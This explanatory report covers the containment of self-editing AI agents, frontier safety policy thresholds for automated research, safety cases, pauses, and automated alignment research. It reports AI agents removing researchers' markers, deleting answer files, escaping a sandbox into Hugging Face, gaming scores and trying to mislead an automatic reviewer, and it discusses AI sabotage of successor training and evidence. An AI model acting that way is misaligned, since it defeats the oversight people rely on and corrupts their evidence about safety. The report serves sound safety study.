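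In 2021 Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously to appear within a decade. The supply of parts still limits how far machines can reproduce, because people make the motors, batteries and computers.

### Containing software that edits itself

Copying software requires no physical parts, so researchers have to build the limits into the system that runs it. In the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment), with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computation. They also logged every prompt, tool call, code change, failure and score, and published the logs.

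A sandbox limits the damage that a bad version can do, but it doesn't show which versions are bad. The log helps researchers identify them. For example, researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of its lineage to find the edit that had removed their markers. The markers had been in code that the agent could edit, and a check is safer in code that the agent can't change. Hyperagents couldn't change the code that scored them or, in the main experiments, the rule that chose parents. They also had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that withholding these tasks prevents the test from leaking but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score used during the search.

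Keeping parts of a system fixed could also make it improve more slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested this for the choice of parents, with five runs per version. Hyperagents' average score across paper review and reward design was 0.428 with randomly chosen parents, 0.491 when they could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, and 0.532 with a fixed rule written by people. The differences weren't statistically significant, but there is no sign that fixing the rule reduced performance.

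Human review is harder to keep up. If a person needs ten minutes to check an edit, 100 edits take about 17 hours and 10,000 take most of a working year. Reviewers can use the lineage to reduce this work by concentrating on the ancestors of a version that someone wants to use. In the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program usually had only a few ancestors. But then no one reads the other versions before they run, which makes the sandbox more important. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxing and controlled tests may become strained or infeasible.

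Sandboxes have already failed to contain AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

### Can a search be both creative and predictable?

Safety rules are easiest to write for foreseeable results, but open-ended search is useful because it produces results people can't foresee. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control the creativity of such a search productively and predictably. For example, a reasonable-seeming rule that at least one foot must touch the ground would have prevented the six-legged robot from learning to walk on its elbows. But the same freedom also let candidates delete answer files and exploit bugs.

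*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints on an open-ended system can become ineffective as the system changes, so people have to keep updating them. It treats aligning such systems as a distinct problem because nobody has specified a fixed objective for them and their aims can change over their lifetime.

One compromise is to allow a lot of freedom inside the sandbox but strictly control what leaves it. This suits a search for mathematical constructions, because a computer can check the result exactly. It works less well for an agent with broad abilities, because the inspectors have to judge something unlike anything they have tested.

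### When does automated research trigger new rules?

AI companies also set limits on their own work through safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Three of these policies include thresholds for automated AI research. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

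| Company and level | What triggers it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, central logs of AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security controls |
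| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | As above, with stricter security |

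Anthropic's doubling threshold is demanding because it requires two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by less. METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether the company has reached the threshold.

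OpenAI's High level is easier to reach, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating for self-improvement in November 2026. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so the definitions in the table may no longer apply.

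Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. These include systems inside an AI company that could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen, based on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and tests of what the systems can do and tend to do. Once research is automated, AI systems may produce much of this evidence, so Anthropic wants the analysis to consider whether they have tampered with it.

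### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Such an argument resembles a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. They require the developer to show that the system is safe, when critics might otherwise have to show that it is dangerous. If a system helps build its successor, an argument made just before public release could come too late, because the system may already have done that work. Google DeepMind's requirement covers large-scale internal use for this reason.

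The argument also needs independent review. When Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model above its automated-research threshold, an outside organization with no financial interest in Anthropic must receive a nearly complete version and publish comments on it. But a reviewer who works from a report can miss whatever the company left out.

An *embedded evaluator* would work inside the company and could observe training and internal use directly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

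### Should developers slow down?

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking as the reasons. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its test environments and expanded monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until they could move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A developer can therefore pause some work without stopping safety research.

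The main argument against slowing down is that rivals might not do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Slowing down also delays benefits, and Zhang and colleagues hope that self-improving AI will bring scientific advances much sooner.

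The argument about rivals is strongest against a long pause by one company. It doesn't apply to a pause that everyone observes, and a company with a six-month lead could stop for two months and still be ahead. Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company has or will soon have a model above the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether they are close. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

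### What binds in law?

Most of these measures are voluntary, including Anthropic's policy and the pledges on embedded evaluators. But California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both laws. It also covers some internal uses of models, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

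These laws don't set a level of research automation at which development has to stop. California can hold a company to its published framework, but the company chooses the thresholds in it and can revise them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI now wants binding national rules based on what models can do. OpenAI supports state laws until Congress acts.

### Can AI help make its successors safe?

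If AI speeds up the development of more capable models, it might also speed up the work of making them safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to retrain a small open model. The agents couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data.

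On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method gained:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives $c = 0.5$. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve. For example, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

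The top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behavior in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, which makes it difficult to score well on a first attempt.

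Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In other cases, it had imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer. None of the flagged methods were reported, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This comes close to an AI system aligning its own successor, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also picked its best data with the same kind of test that produced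 the 65%, so that figure may be too high.

All of this depends on knowing what to measure, because agents can't improve a score for a problem that nobody has noticed. Some problems may appear only during days of independent work, so experiments on them would be slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a danger that remains even if the AI systems doing the research are honest. Much alignment research has no clear score and is hard for people to check, so automated researchers could produce a convincing safety argument with a serious error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developer would then go ahead with false confidence, whereas a failure to find a solution would be obvious. Adding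 more AI reviewers may not help much if they are copies of the same model, since they could all miss the same error.
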